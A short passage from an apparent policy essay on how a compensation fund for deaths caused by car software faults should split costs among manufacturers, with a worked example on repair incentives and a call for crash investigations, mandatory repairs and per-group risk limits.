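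How strongly the fund encourages companies to correct faults depends on how they split its cost. Suppose three companies of equal size share the cost equally, and a fault in one company's cars kills six people a year. The fault costs the fund $60 million a year, but the company responsible pays only $20 million of that, so a $30 million repair would take 18 months to pay for itself. If the fund charged each company for its own victims, the repair would pay for itself in six months. The way the cost is split matters more for cars than for vaccines, because engineers can often remove a software fault, whereas a rare reaction to a vaccine may be unavoidable.

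A fund would therefore need independent crash investigations and mandatory repairs alongside it. It also could not replace the limit on risk to each group, because guaranteeing compensation to a pedestrian's family does not reduce any added danger the cars pose to her.
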